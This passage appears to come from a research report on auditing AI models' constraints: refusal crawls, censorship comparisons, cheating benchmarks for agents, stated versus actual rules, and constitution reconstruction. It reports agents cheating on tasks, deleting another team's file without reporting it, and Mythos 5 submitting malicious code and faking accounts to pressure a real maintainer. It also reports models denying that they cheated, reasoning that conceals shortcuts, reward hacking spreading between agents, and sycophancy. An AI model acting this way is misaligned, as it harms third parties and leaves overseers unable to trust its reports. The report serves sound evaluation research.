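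The result is evidence about behavior because of the third step. A model may list topics it discusses freely and omit ones it refuses, so the program uses the list only as a source of candidates. Finally, another language model groups the refused terms into topics.

To find out how much the crawl misses, Rager and colleagues tried it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics in ten categories. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawl found 30 of the 36 topics, a recall of 0.83. The paper's abstract gives 31, but its table of results adds up to 30, and it lists six different missed topics. Simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 topics, a recall of 0.77 (rounded down), and needed fewer prompts.

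The crawl's lead of two topics is a weak reason to prefer it. Both methods found all 16 topics that involve harm, such as fraud or privacy violations. They missed only requests that are unwelcome for other reasons, such as those that treat the model as a person by sharing a dream with it.

The recall figure also compares the crawl's results with the topics Tulu-3 was trained to refuse, which may differ from the topics it actually refuses. If Tulu-3 discusses dreams despite its training, the crawl was right to leave dreams out. Sending the model a few dozen requests on the six missing topics would show which of them it does refuse. Recall doesn't measure false alarms either, and it doesn't cover topics outside the 36 that the model learned to refuse by accident.

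Some of the 36 topics reflect limits on the model's ability, not constraints in this report's sense. One covers requests for kinds of output the model can't produce, and another covers questions nobody can answer. In these cases the model is like the car that never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is weak. The political refusals that the crawl found in other models are different, because those models could have answered. When the researchers got past DeepSeek-R1's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the model described them in detail.

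### Topics, styles and thresholds

In an early version of the third step, Rager and colleagues put each term into a fixed question, such as one asking for the model's opinion of it. This worked for fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depend on how the user asks. For example, a model will give its opinion of incomplete requests because the question itself is complete. To trigger the refusal, the auditor has to send a request with something missing. Similarly, personal preferences are harmless as a topic, but Tulu-3 was trained not to claim any of its own. Having the model write realistic requests for each term solved much of the problem.

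If a policy responds to the tone, language or apparent purpose of a request rather than its topic, a list of forbidden topics will only approximate the real constraint.

Suppose the model refuses each request about a topic with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often it would refuse at least three of six requests, which meets the cutoff of one half.

| Chance that the model refuses one request | Chance that the crawl lists the topic |
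| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 98% |

The crawl reliably finds near-total bans but almost always misses a topic that the model refuses one time in ten. An auditor interested in partial limits would need to send more requests per topic and should report the refusal rate instead of a yes or no.

Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawl can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or training produced it by accident. The collecting step also relies on a feature that Anthropic's API had at the time but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's lacked.

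### Refusals in a model released as uncensored

The crawl was more useful on models with unpublished training data. One was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model (it writes out its thinking before it answers) that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The crawl found that it refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Taiwan, protests and human rights, which the original Llama discussed. Asking DeepSeek-R1 directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal them. The two methods may therefore have nearly tied on Tulu-3 mainly because that model describes its own limits fairly well.

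Rager and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1's written thinking often ended as soon as it began. They examined 300 replies, half of them refusals. The thinking was empty in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the replies with empty thinking were refusals, which implies about 144 refusals and 96 other replies with empty thinking. Some of those 96 were short, harmless answers, and others were longer answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. A refusal test counts the longer answers as compliance, although a reader looking for censorship would probably want to know about them.

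Empty thinking also turned out to be mostly a symptom. When the researchers forced it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

The AI search company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove the censorship and released the result as R1-1776. Perplexity found no political censorship with its own fixed set of test questions, but the crawl found ten groups of China-related topics that the model refused. The crawl used a version that stored each of the network's numbers in 8 bits to save computing power. The 16-bit version refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the 16-bit version but ran the 8-bit one in its public service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

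Rager and colleagues present this as a success for open-ended crawling over fixed tests. They may be right, but the comparison changed both the testing method and the version of the model. Perplexity's questions might have exposed the refusals just as well if the company had put them to the 8-bit version. The case is much stronger evidence that an auditor must test the exact version users get, because rounding the network's numbers was enough to bring back a constraint that further training had apparently removed.

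### Other companies' models as a baseline

A crawl can show that a model refuses a topic, but not whether the refusal is specific to one company. To test this, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to a target model and seven others, mostly from different companies. They use the seven only to establish how models commonly answer, without assuming that those answers are right or neutral.

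The first of their two measures uses embeddings. If two answers mean nearly the same thing, the distance between their embeddings is close to 0. For a question q, a model's deviation is its average distance from the K − 1 other models' answers:

δ(q, M) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ distance(answer of M, answer of M′), summed over every other model M′.

Averaging δ over the questions gives the model's score. The score can't be interpreted by itself, because even models with no special limits word their answers differently. A t-test therefore checks whether the target's score is higher than the baseline models' by more than chance would explain.

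The other measure uses a language model as a judge to score every answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. If the target gets an 8 on some question and the median of the other models is 2, its deviation on that question is 6. The overall score is the median deviation across questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum test how much this score varies by drawing 20,000 random resamples of the questions.

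They applied both measures to press reports about two companies. The judge column gives the target's median deviation on a 10-point scale minus that of the baseline models, for each of two judges.

| Target and questions | Target's distance | Baseline models' distance | p-value | Judges' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 100 on China | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 and 7 |
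| DeepSeek-R1, 100 on US politics | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta AI Chat, 50 on Meta | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 and 2.5 |

The exact p-values deserve little weight because the questions, all written by one language model, are probably not independent. But DeepSeek-R1's distance on China is about two and a half times that of the other models, and both judges agree. The questions on US politics are a good control, because DeepSeek-R1 would have stood out on them too if it merely had an unusual style or avoided politics in general.

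Arbabi and Kerschbaum also built a limit of known strength into a small Llama model by training it on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The larger DeepSeek-R1's share of the mixture, the higher the resulting model scored, and the difference was visible after one pass through the data.

To check for false alarms, Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each of the eight models in turn as the target. On China and on Meta, both measures flagged only the model already under suspicion. On US politics, where no model was under suspicion, the embedding measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI Chat. The judges flagged neither, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum attributed the alarms to style. They recommend embeddings for cheap screening and the judge for confirmation. This seems sensible, though confirmation then depends on judges that agreed only moderately with each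 other on individual answers.

### The model and the service around it

These results all come from DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service. An Amazon-hosted copy did not stand out on China. Likewise, Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the openly available Llama 4 did not. The limits could come from extra training that only the company's own version received, or from a filter in the software around the model that replaces its answers. An outside tester can't tell which by asking questions, and the difference matters to anyone who plans to run the model on their own computers.

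The result for Amazon's copy is hard to reconcile with the crawl, which found refusals on Chinese politics in a DeepSeek-R1 model that anyone can download. The crawl used the 70-billion-parameter model built from Llama, not the original DeepSeek-R1, and the two models may behave differently. The methods also differ in that a crawl keeps searching around every refusal it finds, whereas the comparison averages over questions chosen in advance, and a few refusals among a hundred answers would hardly move a median. Running the crawl on Amazon's copy would help explain the discrepancy.

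### Limits that all the models share

Comparing a target model with other models can't reveal a limit that they all obey. To see how many models must share a limit before the comparison misses it, suppose the target and some of the seven baseline models refuse a certain kind of question. All refusals are alike, all full answers are alike, and the distance between a refusal and an answer is 1. The judge gives each refusal an 8 and each answer a 2.

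| Baseline models that also refuse | Target's distance | Baseline models' average distance | Target's deviation according to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The embedding measure no longer detects the limit when three of the seven share it, and the judge's measure fails at four, so a limit can go undetected even when some models don't have it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum point out that most of their baseline models come from Western companies and that Asian ones might give different results. If the pool had contained three Chinese models with DeepSeek's limits, the embedding measure could have missed its strongest finding.

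Real models share many limits. All the models that Rager and colleagues crawled refused requests related to human trafficking, harassment and fraud, and they differed mainly on politics. A comparative audit of questions about fraud would measure how much the models' refusals differ from each other, so at most it would identify a model that refuses in an unusual way. These shared refusals are probably among the limits that matter most for safety, and a low deviation score is not evidence that a model lacks them.

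However, the embedding measure can detect a model that lacks a limit all the others obey, because its answers would be far from their refusals. The judge's test would miss this model because it flags only targets that are more evasive than their peers.

The two approaches make up for some of each other's gaps. The comparison needs someone to name a suspicious subject first, and a crawl can supply candidates. The crawl doesn't need other models, so it finds limits that models share as easily as limits peculiar to one model. Comparing the model with a copy from before its safety training, the baseline suggested earlier for ICRL, could also reveal shared limits.

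### How often agents cross a line

Besides refusing some requests, a model that works as an agent has to respect limits while it carries out the tasks it accepts, and it may do so usually but not always. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures these lapses in 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

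In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

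The differences between the highest and lowest scores are too large to be chance, but those near the top could be. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. One cheating run out of five in a single scenario adds 20 / 25 = 0.8 points to the average, which equals GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

An average can also obscure whether a constraint is soft or hard. Suppose an agent is tested equally often in 25 scenarios. Its average cheating rate would be 4 percent if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario, and also if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others. In the first case, the agent has a soft constraint that allows a small rate of violations. In the second, it has a hard constraint with an exception, which someone could exploit by recreating that scenario. Gray Swan publishes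 its data for each environment, and an auditor should read those figures before the average.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's tests of a model named Beam, in which the design of the scenarios determines what counts as an opportunity to cheat. Each scenario states a rule, such as not leaking a secret or not leaving the systems that a security test covers, and offers a way to finish the task by breaking that rule. Only some scenarios also offer an honest way to finish.

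This made a large difference to Beam's behavior. In a hacking exercise that it could solve within the permitted systems, Beam stayed within them in all five runs. When the only solution lay outside, it left them in four runs out of five. If the type of exercise made no difference, all four violations would occur in the same type only about 5 percent of the time. Beam probably had little incentive to leave the permitted systems in the first exercise, so its lack of violations there did not show a constraint. Even if it had an incentive, five runs without a violation would be weak evidence, because by the formula in the first section they are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45 percent.

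Beam's other results were just as uneven. It cheated in 6 of 44 runs where an internal forum contained an insecure fix that would pass the tests. It took a shortcut that harmed other users in 3 of 5 runs where that was the only way to finish the task. A single cheating rate for Beam would depend mostly on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains.

### Stated and unstated limits

Gray Swan's agents know what is off limits, but *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves this unstated. Its tasks make it clear from context that the user expects honest work. For example, an agent designs a protein so that a manager can assess its skills. The researchers plant a clue that leads to a shortcut, such as a colleague's finished designs. The agent cheats if it opens the designs, but not if it only finds the clue.

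| Model | Gray Swan, with declared limits | CheatBench, with implied limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

All three models cheated more on CheatBench, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that the unstated limits are the reason. Phan and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder to their own tasks, telling the model either to work independently or not to cheat. This reduced cheating substantially in some cases, though never reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder to do its own work. Agents can break stated limits too. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with explicit rules, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK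 tested for cheating cheated*. AISI found that the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked afterwards, so asking them was no substitute for watching them.

The CheatBench averages hide even more variation than Gray Swan's. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for a ready-made proof in 62 percent of mathematical research tasks but never cheated in five of the ten categories. Claude Fable 5.1 used a competitor's work in every office task but cheated in only 2 percent of board games. Whether these policies obey the constraint "does not cheat" evidently depends on the kind of task. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

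### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can find out what a constraint is about by comparing two requests that differ in a single respect. Suppose a model refuses to describe the protests of 1989 in Beijing. If it describes the protests of the same year in Leipzig, the constraint is not about protests in general or about 1989. If it also describes the Beijing protests of 1919, the constraint is not about protests in Beijing either.

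When a model answers one request but refuses another that differs in many ways, the auditor can use binary search to find an edit that changes the reply. Suppose sixteen small edits turn the answered request into the refused one. The auditor tests the version with eight edits. If the model refuses it, the auditor searches the first eight edits, and otherwise the last eight, halving the range again after each test. After four tests, the auditor has two versions that differ by one edit and get different replies. If the model's replies are partly random, refusals may become gradually more frequent over several edits instead of starting at a single one.

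CheatBench uses matched pairs of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model estimates the probability of an event twice, once when asked neutrally and once after the user has expressed an opinion. The score is the shift toward that opinion as a share of the largest shift possible. If the estimate rises from 40 to 52 percent, the shift is 12 points out of a possible 60, or 20 percent. The nine models scored between 9 and 35 percent. A test of refusals would miss this behavior because the model answers both times.

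A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change its meaning. In an earlier chess test, many agents told to beat the best chess algorithms used a chess program for help. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence, asking the agents to show their chess ability against other players instead, and cheating fell sharply. The new sentence made it fairly clear that outside help was not allowed, which the old one had left unclear. The agents may therefore have followed the same rule against cheating in both tests, but interpreted the first test as permitting outside help when the researchers did not.

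*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which saw a teammate's attempt to cheat on a shared task. Some of the experiments varied only the label on the attempt. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". Disapproval therefore had some effect, but much less than one would expect if the agents had a firm constraint against cheating that they broke only with permission.

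The effect continued after the task ended. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Both groups got the same problem and differed only in their histories. An auditor who starts every test with a fresh agent would measure the 32 percent rate and have no reason to suspect that an agent's history could raise it to 70 percent.

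## Rules in words: what models say and what their choices show

A rule in plain words is more useful than a cheating rate or a list of refused topics, because people can apply it to cases nobody has tried, while the rate and the list describe only the tests that someone ran. An auditor can get such a rule by asking the model what it will not do, or by having a second model summarize the first model's choices. To check either kind of rule, the auditor gives it to a person or program that has not seen the model's behavior, has them predict what the model will do in new cases, and counts how often they are right.

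### Asking a model for its rules

Refusal discovery used a model's account of its limits only as a source of candidates. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested the account itself. The audit covers 45 categories of harmful request, such as threats and copyright infringement, and has three stages:

1. In a fresh conversation, the model answers five questions about a category. It gives its default response, the conditions under which it refuses, the conditions under which it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. Then it states its policy in one sentence.
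2. A judge model classifies the answers. An absolute rule is to refuse every request in the category. A conditional rule is to refuse unless some condition holds, such as an educational purpose. An adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for a story. If the answers are too vague to test, the judge labels the rule opaque, and it doesn't count toward the score.
3. In new conversations that don't mention the rule, the model receives requests from public benchmarks. A fixed procedure predicts its response from the type of rule. The consistency score is the share of requests for which the prediction is right.

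Mittal audited four models from 2024 and 2025 and collected 47,496 observations. The table shows how many categories received each type of rule.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 |

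The clearest failures are in categories where a model's stated policy was to refuse every request. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it complied with almost all of them, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment.

All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. Given how often each model stated each type, chance would produce 2 or 3 such matches. Mittal concludes that safety training does not lead models to a shared policy, but this conclusion is based on the models' descriptions of their rules. Their behavior may be more alike, since the crawls in the previous section found that different models refuse many of the same things.

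### What the consistency score measures

The score measures self-knowledge less well than it seems to. All 14,072 violations came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. For these requests the procedure predicts a refusal whatever type of rule the model stated, so consistency is the same as the refusal rate. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score however badly it had described its exceptions. The high score of o4-mini therefore shows only that it refuses more often than the other models.

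Mittal included two benchmarks containing harmless requests that sound dangerous, for which stated exceptions would matter. Under the audit's definitions, a model with an absolute rule violates it by answering any request in the category, even a harmless one. These benchmarks produced no violations, although DeepSeek-V3.1, which had 34 absolute rules, refused only 38 percent of the requests in one of them. Mittal takes the absence of violations as confirmation that the other inconsistencies are genuine. More likely, hardly any of these requests were counted in the score, in which case the audit never tested whether the models had described their exceptions correctly.

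The comparison between models is also uneven, because GPT-4.1's adaptive rules seem to have had a much easier test than the absolute rules that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama mostly stated. SORRY-Bench has ten basic requests per category and 200 rewordings of them, in slang, with misspellings or in other languages. GPT-4.1 refused 67 percent of the basic requests but only 23 percent of the rewordings. Judging by the published totals, the audit probably tested adaptive rules on the basic requests alone. GPT-4.1 followed its 32 adaptive rules about 64 percent of the time, which would give about 116 violations with ten requests per rule, and Mittal reports about 113. At the same rate, including the rewordings would have given more than 2,000, but GPT-4.1 had only 1,879 violations of all kinds. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324, not far above DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.264.

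Mittal counted some refusals that o4-mini did not make, because a content filter run by Microsoft's Azure service blocked the requests before the model received them. This is the outside block described in the first section. Some refusals could also have been counted as compliance. The first check for refusals looks for 48 set phrases, and if they are all in English, like Mittal's examples, it could miss a refusal in Chinese. Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models, but it is one of them. A second judge agreed with it on 87 percent of the rules, but would have labeled 13 of o4-mini's absolute rules opaque.

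Some test requests hardly fit their categories. The burglary category includes a question about how to convince a neighbor that part of his yard belongs to the user, and the category on poisoning animals includes a request for a list of ten endangered fish and how to catch them. On any ordinary reading of its stated rules, a model could answer both without breaking them.

Most of these objections don't affect one result. Under its stated rules, Llama-3.3-70B would refuse everything in 36 categories, which contain 80 percent of the basic requests, but it refused only 56 percent of the basic requests. It therefore answered at least 24 percent of them against its stated rules. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. These figures don't depend on the rewordings, though a few requests that fit their categories badly could account for part of them. The models are also at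 least a year old, and the stated rules of newer ones may match their behavior better.

### Following a rule without being able to state it

Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker can state it. Language models can apply a rule fairly well and still state it badly. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four openly available models 100 or 200 labeled examples of a hidden rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and a rule might require three particular attributes to all be high. The researchers checked that only one rule of the kind they were using fit the examples.

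The models then classified new cases and separately stated the rule. Their classifications were right 67 to 83 percent of the time. The rules they stated gave the right answer for only 50 to 63 percent of the same cases, and guessing would get 50 percent. No model named exactly the relevant attributes, and on average they listed about seven, which was nearly all there were. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so the main difficulty was finding and stating it.

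Training can also improve a model's ability to state a rule while weakening its ability to apply it. After training only on stating rules, a smaller model stated the correct rule 96 percent of the time, but the accuracy of its direct classifications fell from 64 percent to chance. Training on both tasks raised both scores above 95 percent. A model that learns to describe its rules better may therefore behave no better, or even worse. This evidence about safety limits is indirect, because the rules tested here came from examples in the prompt, while safety limits come from training.

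### Judgments that did not stop an attack

A much more serious gap between words and conduct appeared in July 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, all with the company's usual cyber safeguards off.

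During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the run from just before the malicious submission. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools with no internet access, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

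After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its attack rate stayed the same, and with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 31 percent. An explicit ban reduced its attacks far more than evidence that the target was real.

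An auditor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would probably have concluded that it had a constraint against attacking real people. However, its answers were judgments about harm and scope, not predictions of what it would do. To test whether the model can predict its own behavior, an auditor could give it the same summary and ask what it would do next.

The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that this might be a test of its alignment, so it may not show the same restraint in ordinary work.

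An auditor can also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Of the replays in which a model attacked, 11 to 57 percent mentioned harm to real people, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned badly about who the maintainer was. For example, it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file.

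Training can make written reasoning a worse guide to conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone reading only the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The concealment here was accidental, but researchers have also deliberately trained models not to confess.

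### Summarizing choices as principles

A summary of choices does not depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. The best-known method for writing one comes from work on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. These labels record choices without reasons. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and use it to train a model. Inverse Constitutional AI goes in the opposite direction and derives a constitution from the choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, break the process into steps:

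1. A language model reads some of the pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices, such as preferring the answer with bullet points.
2. A model applies each principle to each pair, and votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not applicable.
3. The analyst selects a short list, in this study the 30 principles whose combined votes best match the labels.
4. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the list and predicts the preferred answer in new pairs.

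The last step is the test described at the start of this section. On three public datasets, the judge was right 64.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The principles leave more than a third of the choices unexplained. Clifford and colleagues used existing preference data, so their results are about the method, not any model's constraints. To apply the method to a policy, an auditor could have the model under audit make the choices.

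Clifford and colleagues also showed that two different constitutions can be equally accurate. They derived one with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the other with GPT-4o-mini, from the same dataset of conversations. The first emphasizes personal relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the second focuses more on inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. On new pairs, the first was right 65.7 percent of the time and the second 66.0 percent. Accuracy alone therefore can't identify the reasons behind the choices, and ICRL has the same problem with constraints. Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the accuracies matched, so it doesn't show how common such matches are.

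The two lists might make different predictions. One is wrong about 34.3 percent of the pairs and the other about 34.0 percent. If these were all different pairs, the lists would disagree on about 68 percent of pairs. An auditor with two such lists should look for pairs on which they disagree and collect new choices there, since choices on pairs where they agree can't show which list predicts better.

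Many of the principles are also narrow. Half of those in the DeepSeek list applied to at most about 2 percent of the training pairs, and one of them is to prefer the answer with more detailed descriptions of meals. When hardly any principle applies, the judge has to rely on its built-in preferences. An auditor should therefore also run the judge with an empty list and attribute to the constitution only the improvement over that result.

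### Why a list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose someone summarizes the hospital robot's choices in three principles: prefer the faster route, prefer dry floors, and keep out of rooms where patients are asleep. The robot must then choose between a fast, dry route through a ward of sleeping patients and a slow, wet route around it. The first two principles favor the ward and the third favors the detour. The robot will go through the ward if the principles count equally, but take the detour if the third has priority, so the list alone doesn't determine what it will do.

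Three principles can be ranked in six ways, and thirty in about 2.7 × 10³². Principles could also have weights, or their order could depend on the situation. For constraints, the order matters most. A hard constraint outranks every other principle, whereas in a majority vote any principle can be overruled by enough of the others. An auditor who reads "keep out of rooms where patients are asleep" in an unordered list can't tell whether it is a hard constraint or a mild preference.

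Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying the same lists in different ways. The judge and a majority vote agreed on only 73 percent of new pairs. The judge was more accurate on average, at 64.5 percent against 60.7 percent for the vote. This implies that the judge was right in about 57 percent of the cases where the two disagreed, so neither procedure clearly explains how the choices were made. Another method, which let the most accurate applicable principle decide each case, was right 60.1 percent of the time.

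Better principles narrowed the difference. ICAI+, an improved method, discards principles that rarely apply or often fail, and has a model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as preferring complete information unless too much detail obscures accuracy. Such exceptions put part of the missing order into words. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78 percent, and the vote was 64.6 percent accurate, compared with 65.5 percent for the judge. For an audit, the vote is probably the better choice, because anyone can check how it reached its result.

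Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered one of the original principles applicable, they voted for the same answer only 72 percent of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81 percent of the time when it repeated the task, so random variation explains some of this disagreement but not all of it. Rules that models state about themselves also need interpretation, since someone has to decide what counts as an "educational purpose". An auditor who reports a rule in words should also report which model interpreted it and how the principles were to be combined.

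### Testing a rule by changing one concept

A rule can predict a model's choices without identifying what causes them. Suppose the rule is that a model explains lock-picking to locksmiths and refuses everyone else. Locksmiths may also ask more precise questions, and the model may be answering because of the precision. An auditor can separate the two explanations by keeping the question the same and changing only the profession. The previous section used such pairs to find out what a limit is about, but they can also test a rule already put into words.

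Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, automate both the editing of prompts and the writing of rules. A language model identifies the concepts in a prompt, then adds, removes or replaces one of them and adjusts the rest of the sentence to fit. For example, "a man and his son" becomes "a woman and her son". The target model responds to the new prompt, and an automatic checker records whether its behavior changed in the intended way. A language model uses many such trials to write a list of which kinds of edit work and which don't. Another model then uses the list to predict the results of other edits, and its mistakes guide revisions of the list.

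In one task, the edits had to make a model answer a math problem incorrectly. For four models, predictions based on the final lists were correct for 67 to 78 percent of edits to unseen problems, up from 55 to 69 percent with the first drafts. The revisions raised each model's result by 5 to 14 points. In another task, the edits had to produce answers of fewer than 50 words. Predictions were correct at least 87 percent of the time, but the revisions did not improve accuracy for three of the seven models. The predictor could probably predict without the list that a request for brevity leads to a short answer, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the list contained anything new.

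Acting on the rule is a stronger test. When Kalibhat and colleagues used the lists to choose the edits, they could make o4-mini fail on 87 percent of math problems, up from 10 percent. The lists also captured differences between models. Adding irrelevant variables caused errors in GPT-5 but had little effect on o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 models. None of the tasks involved a safety limit, so it is not yet known how well the method works on refusals.

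Concept edits could test a rule's exceptions, which Mittal's audit did not do. Suppose that in the lock-picking case, the conditional rule has an exception only for locksmiths, while the adaptive rule also has one for stories.

| Request for lock-picking instructions | Absolute rule | Conditional rule | Adaptive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A student asks | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Replace the student with a locksmith | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
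| Add that the student is writing a story | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

The first request is like those in SORRY-Bench, in that all three rules give the same prediction for it. The two edits are enough to tell the rules apart, and a model would do well only if it had described its exceptions correctly.

*Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on this kind of prompting, objects to treating such edits as clean experiments because replacing a word changes more than the intended concept. In its example, changing a patient's gender also alters the grammar and the statistical associations of the words. Since many different edits could express the same change, there may be no single answer to how gender affects the reply.

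To separate the effect of a concept from the effect of wording, an auditor can compare each edit with rewordings that leave the concept alone. If replacing "student" with "locksmith" changes the replies to 30 of 100 requests, and harmless rewordings change 25, the profession probably has little effect. GPT-4.1's 44-point drop in refusals on reworded requests shows how large the effect of wording can be. The auditor should also express the profession in several ways, such as "I'm a locksmith" and "I repair locks for a living". If they all change the reply much more often than the harmless rewordings do, the rule is probably about locksmiths rather than a particular word.

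## The three methods applied to one agent

An auditor needs a rule in mind before testing it with edited requests. To compare how the three methods find one, suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that never refunds more than $200. The agent and its figures are invented, but *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes real products that do similar work.

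The auditor doesn't know about the limit and starts with a log of 1,000 conversations, each with one refund request. Twelve customers asked for more than $200, and none of them got the money. The smallest of these requests was for $230, and the largest refund the agent paid was $187.

### Mining the log

A miner with the template "no refund is above ___" fills in $187, the tightest limit that fits the log. Any limit from $187 to $229 would also fit. An auditor might guess $200 because companies often choose round numbers, but the log contains no evidence for it over other limits in that range.

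The miner also returns accidental rules. For example, "The agent never refunds purchases made with a foreign gift card" holds because nobody asked for such a refund. Other rules hold by chance. Suppose the agent turns down 30 percent of requests for ordinary reasons, such as a missing receipt, and the miner checks 200 details (a brand, a delivery region) that each occur in only two conversations. For each detail, the chance that the agent turned down both requests is 9 percent, so the miner will report about 18 false rules of the form "never refunds this brand".

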